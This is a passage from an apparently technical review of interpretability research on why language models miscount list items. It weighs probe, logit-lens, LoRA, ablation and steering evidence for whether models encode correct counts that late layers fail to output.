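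The misalignment view also has to explain a gap in the digits-only scores. On entity counting, retrained rows reached 60.7% and the probe reached 98.7%. Garcia attributes most of the difference to competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens, but those tokens are excluded when only digits are allowed. Variation between prompts is a more plausible reason. In entity counting, 84% of the variation in the final vectors was among prompts with the same count, compared with 56% for list length, so the retrained rows had to handle much more variation unrelated to the answer.

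Sunnam and colleagues also repaired the unembedding, using a probe to guide the change. They report that updating about 0.001% of the parameters raised counting accuracy by up to 80% across six models and left general abilities intact. If this holds across prompt formats, it would improve on the earlier repair, whose rows cut accuracy in half in the chat format. But it has the same weakness when used to test what causes the errors, because the experimenter learns from the probe which direction the output layer should read.

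### Items in the list and the end of the prompt

Some of Garcia's main probe results come from the items' positions rather than the answer position. The probe with an R² of 0.997 used the average of the vectors at the items' positions. No single position in the network holds this average, and the unembedding never receives it.

Averaging across items can do part of the counting for a probe. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that each item carries information about its place in the count. Suppose four items carry the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 2.5, and a probe can double that and subtract 1 to get the total, 4. The probe would succeed even if the model had a routing failure and never moved the total to the end of the prompt.

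Garcia partly answers this objection with separate probes at the last token of the prompt, which also reached an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. Ait Hou and colleagues recovered the length of a list from the final vector at the answer position in 92% to 98% of cases, in seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The count is therefore available in many models at the position where they produce the answer, but Ait Hou and colleagues caution that a high probe score does not show that the unembedding reads the same direction.

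The count may appear early because an attention head that weights all positions equally leaves a rough histogram of the prompt at the last token, even in the first layer. If a passage mentions cats more often, the vector at that token changes, and a probe can turn the change into a number even if the model has not worked out an answer to the question. If the count's direction is only a by-product of attention, there is no reason to expect it to line up with the output layer's digit rows.

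Models may also keep counts for purposes other than stating a number. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* studies how open models track their position in a line of text to predict where the line will break. A count like this should line up with the row for the newline token, and we could learn little about a failure to count from its angle to the digit rows.

### Retraining the attention heads

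The repair that worked in free generation did not change the unembedding. Garcia adapted the query and value matrices, which help determine how strongly an attention head weights each position and what information it copies. The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adaptation had 7.67 million trainable numbers across all 36 layers.

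After 200 training steps, Qwen3-8B scored 91.7% on entity counting when its next token had to be the answer and it could choose any token. In free generation, it scored 83.1% on a mixture of entity counting, character counting and addition, and about 95% to 97% on entity counting alone. The output layer's original digit rows could therefore read the count once the rest of the network passed it to them in a different form.

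Garcia argues that the adaptation moves the count into a direction that the digit rows can read. The result also fits a routing failure, in which the original attention heads bring too little of the count to the answer position. The adaptation raised the probe's R² in the last layer from 0.974 to 0.998, which supports the routing explanation. The adaptation seems to have made the count more precise as well as easier to read. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.974 means a typical error of about 0.42. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right count only about 77% of the time. At 0.998, the typical error is about 0.12, and rounding is almost always right.

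Garcia supports the realignment account with the logit lens. At the last layer, the median rank of the correct digit among all tokens improved from 55,980 to 1. But the lens at the last layer should match the model's own output. Elsewhere, Garcia reports that the correct digit ranked between 9 and 93 in the original model's output, depending on the count. A lens that omits the final normalisation step could produce this mismatch, so the size of the reported improvement is unreliable.

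A comparison of training locations raises the same problem. Garcia expected the query and value matrices to be the right place for a repair, but writes that the comparison "showed the opposite". With one training run per location, adapting only the MLP blocks gave 96.0% accuracy in generation, and adapting the query and value matrices gave 63.5%. Garcia still prefers the query and value repair, because the lens ranked the correct digit 9th after it and 3,384th after the MLP repair. But a model that picks its highest-scoring token cannot output a digit ranked 3,384th. Either the model wrote the digit at a later position, or the lens did not reproduce the model's output. Adapting the attention key matrix instead brought the correct digit to rank 1 but gave only 49.5% accuracy.

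Training on hundreds of counting examples may also teach a network a new way to count or to format its answer. Counting improved whether training changed the unembedding, the attention heads or the MLP blocks, so improvement from training one part does not show that the original error arose there.

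## Whether a count that can be decoded is one the model uses

Much of the case against missing representations rests on probes, but a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the count. A probe can succeed by memorizing its training examples, or by reading another quantity that rises with the count, such as prompt length. Even if it reads the count itself, later layers may not use it, as Belinkov points out. Venkatesh nevertheless treats a successful probe as proof that the model encodes the count and only fails to express it.

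### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on vectors of several thousand numbers can memorize many examples. If "apple" appears in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn to recognize the word and output 2, the number of p's in it, even if the model encodes nothing about p's.

Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe has memorized its answers instead of decoding them from the model. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. For letter counting, "apple" might get the count 3 and "berry" the count 0. The model can't have encoded these invented counts, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which count goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that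 scores 95% on real counts and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence that the model encodes the real counts.

Datta and colleagues did not run control tasks, arguing that keeping the training and test words separate already prevents memorization. This argument is sound for random counts. Memorizing 3 for "apple" does not help a probe predict the random count for "berry", a word it was not trained on, so its control accuracy would be close to chance.

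Even when a probe is trained and tested on different words, those words can share tokens. Suppose the tokenizer makes "ness" the last token of both "kindness" and "happiness". The word-level probe reads the vector at the last token, so it could learn from "kindness" that "ness" goes with at least two s's and apply this to "happiness". A control task that assigns each word a random count would not reveal the problem, because the counts for the "ness" words would be unrelated. Using different final tokens, as well as different words, for training and testing would prevent it. Datta and colleagues did separate tokens this way for their single-token probes, so the objection does not apply to those results.

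High selectivity also does not show which property a probe decodes. Words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one, so a probe that decodes word length will predict real counts fairly well and random counts no better than chance.

### Count and prompt length

Venkatesh probed for the count using 13 prompts that repeat "apple" between 3 and 15 times and are otherwise identical, so prompt length tracks the count exactly. For every layer, Venkatesh used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the count from the vector at the last token. Venkatesh tested the regression on each prompt after fitting it to the other 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward.

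Each added "apple" raises the count by one and lengthens the prompt by one token. The count therefore always equals the prompt length minus a constant, so a probe scores exactly as well by reading the length as by reading the count.

A network can easily represent the length of its prompt. Suppose an attention head in the first layer attends equally to all positions, and the prompt has 30 tokens besides the *n* items. The start token then receives a weight of 1/(*n* + 30), which falls from 1/33 to 1/45 as *n* rises from 3 to 15. A straight line fitted to this weight predicts *n* for held-out prompts with an R² of about 0.99. The weight would be the same if all the items were different words.

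At the embedding layer, before any attention, R² was −0.17. All 13 prompts end in the same token, so their vectors at that position start out identical, and the regression can only predict the average of the 12 training counts. This gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17 whatever the model does later. Venkatesh concludes that the count emerges during the computation, but the same would be true of length.

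Venkatesh also compared repeated words with lists of different words. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. Yet the model miscounted ten repeated words and correctly counted ten different ones. Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more cleanly where it fails. But the repeated-word prompts differ only in length, while the lists of different words also vary in content, which adds noise to the vectors, so a length signal would also be easier to read from the repeated words.

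Probe scores did not track success across models either. At the final layer, R² was 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which miscounts ten apples, but 0.86 and 0.84 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, which count them correctly.

To separate the two quantities, an experimenter has to vary the number of target items and the length of the list independently:

| List | Number of apples | Number of items | Prediction of a probe that reads length |
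|---|---|---|---|
| 6 apples | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 apples, 4 pears | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 apples, 7 pears | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 apples | 10 | 10 | 10 |

One of Venkatesh's prompts, a list of nine apples and one banana, could have shown whether a probe decodes the number of apples or the length of the list. A probe trained only on lists of apples should predict 9 in the first case and 10 in the second. But Venkatesh reports probes only for lists of identical words and lists of entirely different words. All five models miscounted the apples in the mixed list, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, as a model that relied on length would.

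Another way to test this is to add unrelated text before the list, which changes the length of the prompt but not the list. Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of filler before lists of common words and found that Qwen 2.5 32B still counted five items correctly 90% of the time, compared with 100% without the filler. They also made lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york". For lists with an even number of items, the model gave the number of items in roughly 65% to 78% of cases and the number of words in at most 12.5%. So this model's answers do not simply follow the length of the prompt or the number of words. Both tests examine only the model's answers, so they do not establish what a probe reads.

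Dai and Fan ran the full version of the test on six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They mixed a target item with distractors and varied the count and the list length separately. Regression probes, which they call linear readouts, recovered the count with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99 and the length with an R² of 0.37 to 1.00. The absolute cosine between the count and length directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.42, so the models encode the count at least partly separately from the length.

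This result supports the critics of the missing-representation view, but also casts doubt on probes trained only on identical items. Dai and Fan's readout, fitted to identical items, did not work on the mixed lists. It may have learned list length, or a form of the count that appears only in uniform lists.

The readouts for mixed lists were also imprecise. They came within one item of the right count in 43% to 86% of trials but matched it exactly in only 19% to 29%. The models' own answers were exact in 10% to 48% of trials, and three of the six models were exact more often than their readouts. For those three, the readouts are not evidence that the model represented an exact count it did not output.

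### Probes on wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues used a larger set of prompts and stronger controls. They trained ridge regressions on the last-layer vector at the answer position, using 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length from 3 to 15. They then rounded each prediction to a whole number.

They point out that many cases in which the probe is right and the model wrong would occur even if the two were unrelated. A probe that is right on 92% of all lists would then be right on about 92% of the lists that the model miscounts. The observed number of such cases was within 2 percentage points of this calculation for every model. The researchers therefore measured the probe's accuracy separately on lists that the model counted correctly and lists that it miscounted. They also trained a second probe to predict the number that the model gave as its answer. The R1-Distill model in this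 comparison is a version of Qwen 32B that the company DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, and OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe for the true count, model right | Probe for the true count, model wrong | Probe for the model's answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 95.3% | 89.1% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 95.4% | 85.1% | 44.8% |
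| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 97.0% | 86.4% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 94.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 76.3% |

On miscounted lists, the probe recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. The gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's was widest at certain list lengths. Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of 11 correctly 5% of the time, while the probe was right on 85% of them. The model never counted lists of 15 correctly, while the probe was right on 93%.

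To check for memorization, the researchers shuffled the counts among the vectors and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to about 7%, close to the 1 in 13 expected from guessing. Always choosing the most common true count among a model's errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. These controls rule out a probe that fits arbitrary labels or exploits uneven numbers of examples, but not one that reads length, because that probe would also do poorly on shuffled counts.

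Length may still explain part of the result. In the common-word lists that Ait Hou and colleagues give as examples, every item is a single token, so prompt length again determines the count. Their lists of random strings have about four times as many tokens per item. Training a probe on common words and testing it on random strings would be a good way to separate count from length. The researchers describe such a transfer test for Qwen 2.5 32B but do not report its outcome in their main results.

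The unembedding, itself a linear map, recovers the first token of the model's answer from the vector after normalisation. The probe for the model's answer does worse, and was right on only 40% to 76% of the miscounted lists, because ridge regression has to fit the answers as a linear function of the vector. A model that answers 12 for lists of 11, 12 and 13 items does not produce answers that rise steadily with anything in the vector. In models that write "11" as two tokens, the second digit also depends on a later run through the network. The probe's low accuracy therefore does not establish that the vector holds the true count more clearly than the model's answer. Ait Hou and colleagues also say that the contrast between the two probes is weaker for OLMo and Llama.

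Finally, they trained a probe for Qwen 2.5 32B on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. It was never right, and its average prediction stayed at about 9.9 for every longer length in each of the four layers they show. When they left out only a single length from 11 to 14 during training, the probe predicted that length correctly more than 70% of the time.

A single direction that extended steadily with the count would have supported predictions beyond 10. The simple length signal from an evenly spread attention head would have too, giving roughly 13 for a list of 15. The probe must have relied on something more complicated. The vectors for successive counts may lie along a curve. A straight line can closely fit a short stretch of a curve, but its predictions go wrong once the curve bends away.

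### Readouts by depth

Dai and Fan asked how exact the decoded count is, where in the network it is most exact, and what happens to it beyond a model's counting capacity. They read the vector at the prompt's last token a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and at the final layer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 26B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen3.6 35B and Llama 3.3 70B. The lists contained identical items, and the test data included counts absent from the readout's training data.

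R² was between 0.94 and 0.999 everywhere. But for counts spread evenly from 1 to 50, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about 1.4 items, so rounding the decoded value would usually give the wrong count.

Dai and Fan therefore also measured how often the rounded readout matched the true count. Within each model's capacity, the best readout was exact in 69% to 96% of cases. Three of the models gave the exact count about as often as their readouts did, and the other three did so less often, by 19 to 38 percentage points. The readout was most often exact in the early layers, and its exact-match rate fell by 20 to 50 points by the last layer.

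Beyond a model's capacity, the readout gave the exact count in at most 11% of cases at any layer, less often than the model itself. In the earliest layer tested, the predicted count still rose with the true count in five of the six models, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item. In the last layer, it fell as the true count rose in all six. Only a rough representation of size remains past the capacity limit, so these failures don't fit the claim that a model represents the right number but fails to output it.

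### Edits at the last token

To test whether the models use the count at the last token, Dai and Fan changed the vector there along the direction the readout had found. If later layers rely on that direction, moving a vector from the value for 20 items to the value for 30 should push the answer towards 30.

Across about 1,500 generated answers, the edits almost never changed the answer. This held in every model and at nearly every depth. The edits were large enough to matter. In the last layer of one model, a shift of 20 counts moved the vector by 57% of the distance between the real vectors for the two counts. The only exception was in the last two of the four layers tested in gpt-oss-120b, where extreme edits sometimes produced the same wrong number regardless of the target.

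Replacing the whole vector did change the answer. Dai and Fan ran a donor prompt with a different count and copied its final-layer vector at the last token into the original run. Each model then gave the donor prompt's answer, judged by its first token, in all 20 trials. The models also gave that answer when Dai and Fan copied everything except the component along the count direction, but never when they copied that component alone.

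The transplant in the final layer proves little by itself, because the output depends entirely on that vector. Also, the count direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two counts' vectors, so copying everything else copies nearly the whole vector. Dai and Fan acknowledge this and claim only that the count direction does not carry the answer. A separate ablation supports that claim. Averaging out the count direction in the last layer tested left all 20 correct answers intact in every model, while averaging out the directions of the answer tokens' unembedding rows made at least 14 of them wrong.

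Transplanting the last token's vector reliably made the model give the donor's answer only from layer 19 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 of 36 in gpt-oss-120b, layer 28 of 30 in Gemma and layer 68 of 80 in Llama. Before that point, even replacing the whole vector had little effect, because later attention heads could collect information from the items again. The readout at the last token was therefore most exact in early layers, where the answer barely depends on that token's vector.

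Dai and Fan ablated the count direction on prompts that the models answered correctly. Their result therefore supports the suggestion from Garcia's everyday prompts that a model can count correctly without its output depending on the direction a probe identifies.

### Edits across the list

If later layers get the count from the items, an edit must change the vectors at those items to affect the answer. In a list of identical words, the vectors at the seventh and tenth items differ only because of what comes before each item. Dai and Fan found the directions along which these vectors change through a list, then shifted the vectors along those directions so that, for example, the vector at the seventh item resembled the usual vector at the tenth. They did this at every item from a chosen starting point onward and measured how much the answer changed. A slope of 1 between the size of the shift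 and the change in the answer would mean that a shift of three items changes the answer by three.

| Model | Layer with the largest effect | Slope | Slope for a random shift of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
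| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the first three models, the answer moved in the direction of the edit, but not by the full amount. This is causal evidence that these models use information stored at the items and read it about halfway through the network. The edit had no effect at the earliest layer tested or after the answer had formed at the last token. In the other three models, the edit hardly changed the answer. Dai and Fan suggest that these models may read the items at a layer between the four tested, or by a route that the edit does not affect.

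The edit cannot fully separate count from position, because the tenth identical item is also the item in tenth place. It also shifts directions that account for 64% to 99.9% of the variation among the items' vectors, so the result does not isolate a narrow signal dedicated to counting.

For lists beyond a model's capacity, where the models fail, the slope fell to 0.1 or less in all six, so the experiment found no usable count there. It shows the models using a count only on lists where they mostly succeed.

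Dai and Fan also tested whether the models carry a running count forward as the list grows. They replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a donor list, from an early layer upward, and then added new items. Suppose the original list has 12 items, the donor list has 20, and 5 more items follow. A model that recounts the text should answer 17, and one that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer 25. The answers exactly matched the count continued from the donor list in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Transplants from a list with the same count changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing only one, two or four items also had no effect, so the running count depends on several recent items together.

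### A count that controls line breaks

The clearest demonstration that a model uses a count comes from a task that doesn't require it to state a number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model placed the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

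The character count restarts at every new line, so it is not tied to prompt length as the number of apples is. A linear probe predicted it after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single direction. When they averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them.

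They tested this six-dimensional space in two ways. When they set it to zero in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break but changed little elsewhere. Removing a random space of the same size served as the comparison. In the second test, they edited the vectors for a line of 42 characters that should end before the word "aluminum":

new vector = old vector − average vector for the old count + average vector for the chosen count

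They applied this to the last two tokens in three neighboring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Dai and Fan's edits at the last token moved the vector along a straight line and had no such effect. The results may differ partly because an edit along a curve produces a vector that the network would normally encounter, while an edit along a straight line can leave the curve.

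Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the network read the count. Certain attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for these two quantities have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a head multiplies them by its matrices, a character count lines up almost perfectly with a line width slightly larger than itself, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. Several heads respond at different distances from the edge, and together they give the number of characters left. Changing the model's representation of this number also changed its prediction of a line break.

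The researchers began looking for this mechanism with probes and patching but made little progress. They later realized that they had trained their probes on quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They got further by first mapping which internal features influenced the prediction of a line break. Studies of list counting run the same risk, because the experimenter chooses "number of items" as the target and the model may track something else.

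Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism was so clear because the model performs the task well and because wrapped text is common in training data. Repeated apples are rare in that data. The line-breaking count also doesn't need to be exact, because a line break depends mainly on whether the next word is longer than the space left. The probes after layer 1 had a typical error of 5 characters, which later layers reduce. To answer "how many characters are in this line?", the model would have to turn the same curve into a single number, and the experiments did not test whether it can.

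## Whether changing late-layer components repairs the answer

If a late component overrides a correct count, removing it should restore that count, not just produce a different wrong answer. The repair should also work on lists of different lengths, since a model that answers 10 every time will be right on lists of ten items without counting them. Answers that were already correct should stay the same.

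*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) reports a case outside counting that comes close to meeting this standard. When the worked examples in a prompt have wrong labels, GPT-J answers more accurately if its prediction is taken from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Zeroing only the late-layer attention heads recovers almost all of this gain, while zeroing only the MLP blocks recovers much less. The late heads attend to the mislabeled examples, which explains where the wrong answer comes from. Counting prompts, however, contain no false answers to copy, and most of the components suspected of causing counting errors are MLP blocks.

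### Removing one block from two Llama models

Venkatesh asked five small instruction-tuned models to count ten space-separated apples and reply with only the number. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Venkatesh then applied the logit lens before and after each part of the late layers to find where the wrong number first ranked above the other numbers. In the 1B model, "12" ranked first among the numbers before the MLP block in layer 14 of 16, and "8" ranked first after it. Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correctly encoded count.

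But 12 is the wrong count for a list of ten apples. The top-ranked number under the lens at this point was "12" for every list length tested, from 7 to 15, so it was correct only for the list of 12. Venkatesh takes the constant reading to mean that the block receives the same input whatever the length. That can't be literally true, because a probe at the same layer predicts the number of apples with an R² of 0.997, which it could not do unless the vector changed with the list.

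Zeroing the block's output in the 1B model gave these answers:

| Apples in the list | Normal answer | Answer with the block zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

Removing the block doesn't change the model's answer for ten apples, the case used to identify the block. For the longer lists, the answer changes from 8 to 16. The model also gets eight apples wrong, which was the only correct answer in the table before the removal. The block therefore affects some outputs, but no result suggests that it was suppressing a correct count. Other components may have compensated for the missing block.

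Llama-3.2-3B gives the override account better support. There the suspect is the MLP block in layer 26 of 28. Venkatesh removed it in two ways, by zeroing its output and by replacing the output with its average on lists of ten different words:

| Apples in the list | Top number before the block | Top number after the intact block | Answer, block zeroed | Answer, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
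| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |

With the averaged block, the model also answered 8 for eight apples and 14 for fifteen. In total, it was right on three of six lists and off by one on the others. Because the replacement vector is the same for every list, the variation in the answers from 8 to 14 must come from other parts of the network. This is good evidence that a roughly correct count is still present in this model and can reach the output.

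However, the replacement comes from ten-item lists, which this model counts as having 11 items, so it may bias every answer towards numbers around 11. Zeroing, which avoids this bias, was much less effective. An average over lists of many lengths would be a fairer replacement.

The result for ten apples also raises doubts about the logit lens. The lens ranked "10" first just before the block, so zeroing the block should have produced 10 if nothing later interfered, but the model still answered 14. Either the last two layers also promote 14, or the lens ranking was wrong. An MLP block in layer 22 had already moved "14" into first place, and "10" overtook it only in layer 24, so the correct number led for a small part of the run.

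Both ways of removing the block moved the logit difference towards the correct number at every length, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Venkatesh treats this as proof that the block is decisive. But the difference compares the correct number only with the model's usual wrong one, so it can improve without the model answering correctly. For ten apples, averaging the block improved the difference by 3.75 points, but the model answered 11.

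Llama-3.2-3B keeps giving the wrong answer 14 until the list reaches about 30 apples. Its answers then drift upwards and exceed 40 for lists of 35 to 40 apples, so some information about the list's size still influences the output.

### Commas, line breaks and reworded questions

Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made Llama-3.2-3B count ten of them correctly. No separator helped Llama-3.2-1B. The paper gives contradictory results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, reporting in one place that commas corrected the count and in another that no separator did.

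Venkatesh says that an unbroken run of space-separated words triggers the late block, and that answers improve with separators because they keep it from firing. The measurements in the 3B model don't quite fit this explanation. With spaces, the block raised the wrong answer, "14", relative to the correct one, "10", by 1.75 logits. If the block had stopped firing with separators, its contribution would have been about zero. Instead, it favored "10" by 4.13 logits with commas, 3.13 with bars and 2.13 with line breaks.

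The reversal may occur because commas make the count clearer. Hasani and colleagues found that models use separators as shortcuts for tracking the number of items so far. If a comma strengthens the count before it reaches the late layers, the same block may pass on the count when it is clear and default to 14 when it is weak.

Some separators help more than others. Dai and Fan report that one frontier model counts a's up to 89 when commas separate them but only up to 19 when section signs do. Both marks break up the run of items, so a trigger that responds only to plain spaces would not explain the difference. Commas can also make counting worse. Llama-3.2-1B correctly counts ten different words separated by spaces but answers 14 when they are separated by commas.

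Rewording the question also changed the answer. The 3B model answered 14 to the original wording, 8 to two other wordings, and 10, the correct answer, to versions that asked "how many" or asked for a tally. Even in the "how many" version, the block in layer 26 pushed towards 14 by 1.06 logits. A push towards a wrong number therefore causes an error only when the correct number's lead is too small to offset it.

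Preventing the wrong number from forming doesn't make the model give the right one, either. When a banana replaces one of the ten apples, the block in layer 22 no longer writes "14", but the model answers 8 even though nine apples remain.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh also replaced "apple" with other tokens. Ten copies of "cat", "the", "a" or "X" again produced 8, while ten copies of the digit 0 or 1 produced 10, and ten 7s produced 9. The paper attributes this difference to a block that recognizes lists of repeated words, but it is equally possible that the model keeps better track of repeated digits. Each result comes from a single prompt, and running it with ten random seeds adds no evidence because greedy decoding gives the same output every time.

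### Different errors on identical lists

Ait Hou and colleagues tested a broader set of lists. For each length from 3 to 15 they made 20 lists of common English words, 20 of rare words, 20 in a single foreign language, 20 that mixed several languages and 20 of random strings. All seven models received the same 1,300 prompts:

| Model | Accuracy at lengths 10, 12 and 14 minus accuracy at 11, 13 and 15 | Accuracy on common words | Accuracy on random strings |
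|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points | 58% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points | 70% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points | 86% | 93% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | +39 points | 45% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 38% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 43% | 54% |

Four of the models clearly favor even numbers. Qwen 2.5 32B tends to answer 12 for lists of 11 common words and 14 for lists of 15. Llama's wrong answers are almost always too low, and OLMo's cluster on a few mid-range numbers, especially 11. The patterns are distinctive enough that a classifier given 40 wrong answers from one model could identify the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

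These differences make it less likely that one shared limit on the input causes all the errors. The errors look more like the result of each model's learned biases toward particular numbers. Model family alone doesn't explain these biases. Gemma 2 9B does not share the larger Gemma's tendency to give even answers for odd lengths, and it gives the same answer for longer lists.

Every model counted random strings better than common words, by 7 to 24 points. Qwen's tokenizer splits a list of 11 random strings from the benchmark into 49 tokens, and a list of 11 common words into 11. Splitting the items into more tokens therefore did not make them harder to count.

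Qwen 2.5 32B never counted 15 common words correctly but was right on 90% of the lists of 15 random strings. A late component that pushed every list of 15 towards 14 would have caused errors on both. Random strings differ from one another more than common words do, which Ait Hou and colleagues mention as a possible advantage. The model may represent the count of distinctive items more precisely, making it harder for a preference for even numbers to change the answer. A component that responds specifically to lists of common words could produce the same gap, so a firm conclusion would require measuring the precision of the count on each kind of list.

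### Rescaling late MLP blocks

To look for the source of the even answers, Ait Hou and colleagues calculated how much each late MLP block contributed to the contest between the right and wrong digits:

contribution = (block's output) · (unembedding row for the correct digit − row for the wrong digit)

A negative value means that the block raises the wrong digit's logit relative to the correct one's. In eight near misses by Qwen 2.5 32B, the MLP blocks contributed most of the push toward the wrong digit. The two logits are often close enough that a modest change could correct the answer. In one example, with the leading "1" of "11" already in place, the model gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and "1" 11.1%, a difference of about 2.1 logits.

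The researchers then multiplied the output of one block at a time by 0, which ablates the block, or by −0.5, which reverses its effect at half strength. If a block gives "12" an advantage of two points over "11", multiplying by 0 removes that advantage, and multiplying by −0.5 gives "11" an advantage of one point. Multiplying by −0.5 can therefore produce the right number even when removing the block would not.

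One choice of layer and multiplier fixed six of the eight near misses. But the researchers had tried 32 combinations, 16 layers with two multipliers each, and the best of 32 results on only eight examples is likely to look better than it is. So they collected all the failures on common-word lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, about 100 per model. They split these randomly in half, chose the best layer for the −0.5 multiplier on one half, measured the repair rate on the other, and repeated this 20 times.

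The repair rate was 20% in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Gemma 2 27B it was 5.5%, although it had been about 69% in an earlier sample of eight failures. Gemma makes the same kind of odd-to-even error as Qwen but had a lower repair rate, so a change that repairs an error in one model may not repair a similar error in another.

The method fixed 28% of the errors in Mistral Small 24B, more than in any other model, although Ait Hou and colleagues had predicted almost no repairs. In their first models, the method had seemed to help most when the wrong answers clustered on a few neighboring numbers, and Mistral's errors are more scattered.

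Even a repair rate of 20% to 25% is weak evidence that the model held the correct count. If an intervention stops a model from answering 12 on a list of 11, the model must give another number, and 11 and 13 are the obvious alternatives, so it could answer 11 without having held the correct count. A useful comparison would be a change that moves the model off its most frequent answer but has no connection to the count.

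Applying the −0.5 multiplier more generally in Qwen 2.5 32B fixed 84 answers and broke 182. When the multiplier was varied between 0 and 1.25 on all 1,300 prompts, accuracy went from 75.5% to 86.5% on even counts and from 65.3% to 58.1% on odd counts. In the paper's full results, the unaltered model scored about 84% on even counts and 59% on odd counts, so the lower even score and higher odd score probably come from weakening the block. Total accuracy, weighted by the number of prompts, was about 70% at one end of the range and 71% at the other. The block helps determine whether the model answers with an even number or a neighboring odd one, and weakening it mostly replaces one set of errors with another.

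A different intervention moved Gemma as well. The researchers averaged a late layer's vectors for each true count and changed the vector at the answer position as follows:

new vector = old vector + β · (average for the true count − average for the wrong answer)

with β set to 2, 4 or 8. At best, this repaired about 33% of the selected failures in Qwen 2.5 32B, 43% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 28% in Gemma. It requires the experimenter to know the true count, so a success shows that the vector can be made to produce that answer, not that the model had worked it out. It also did a great deal of damage. On a sample of lists that Gemma had counted correctly, comparable steering reduced accuracy from 100% to 35%. Moving the vector until a probe read the true count had no effect at all, much as in the edits that Dai and Fan made at the last token.

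### Crowded counts in two larger models

Some interventions correct more answers than they break. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, 2026) studied two models with about 30 billion parameters that count accurately at low numbers but fail at higher ones. Suppressing MLP blocks in the late layers raised accuracy on high counts by up to 20% and preserved performance on low ones.

Bai and Mehrotra also averaged the models' internal vectors for each count and measured the distance between neighboring averages. The averages for neighboring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighboring low counts, but probes could still recover the count when the answer was wrong.

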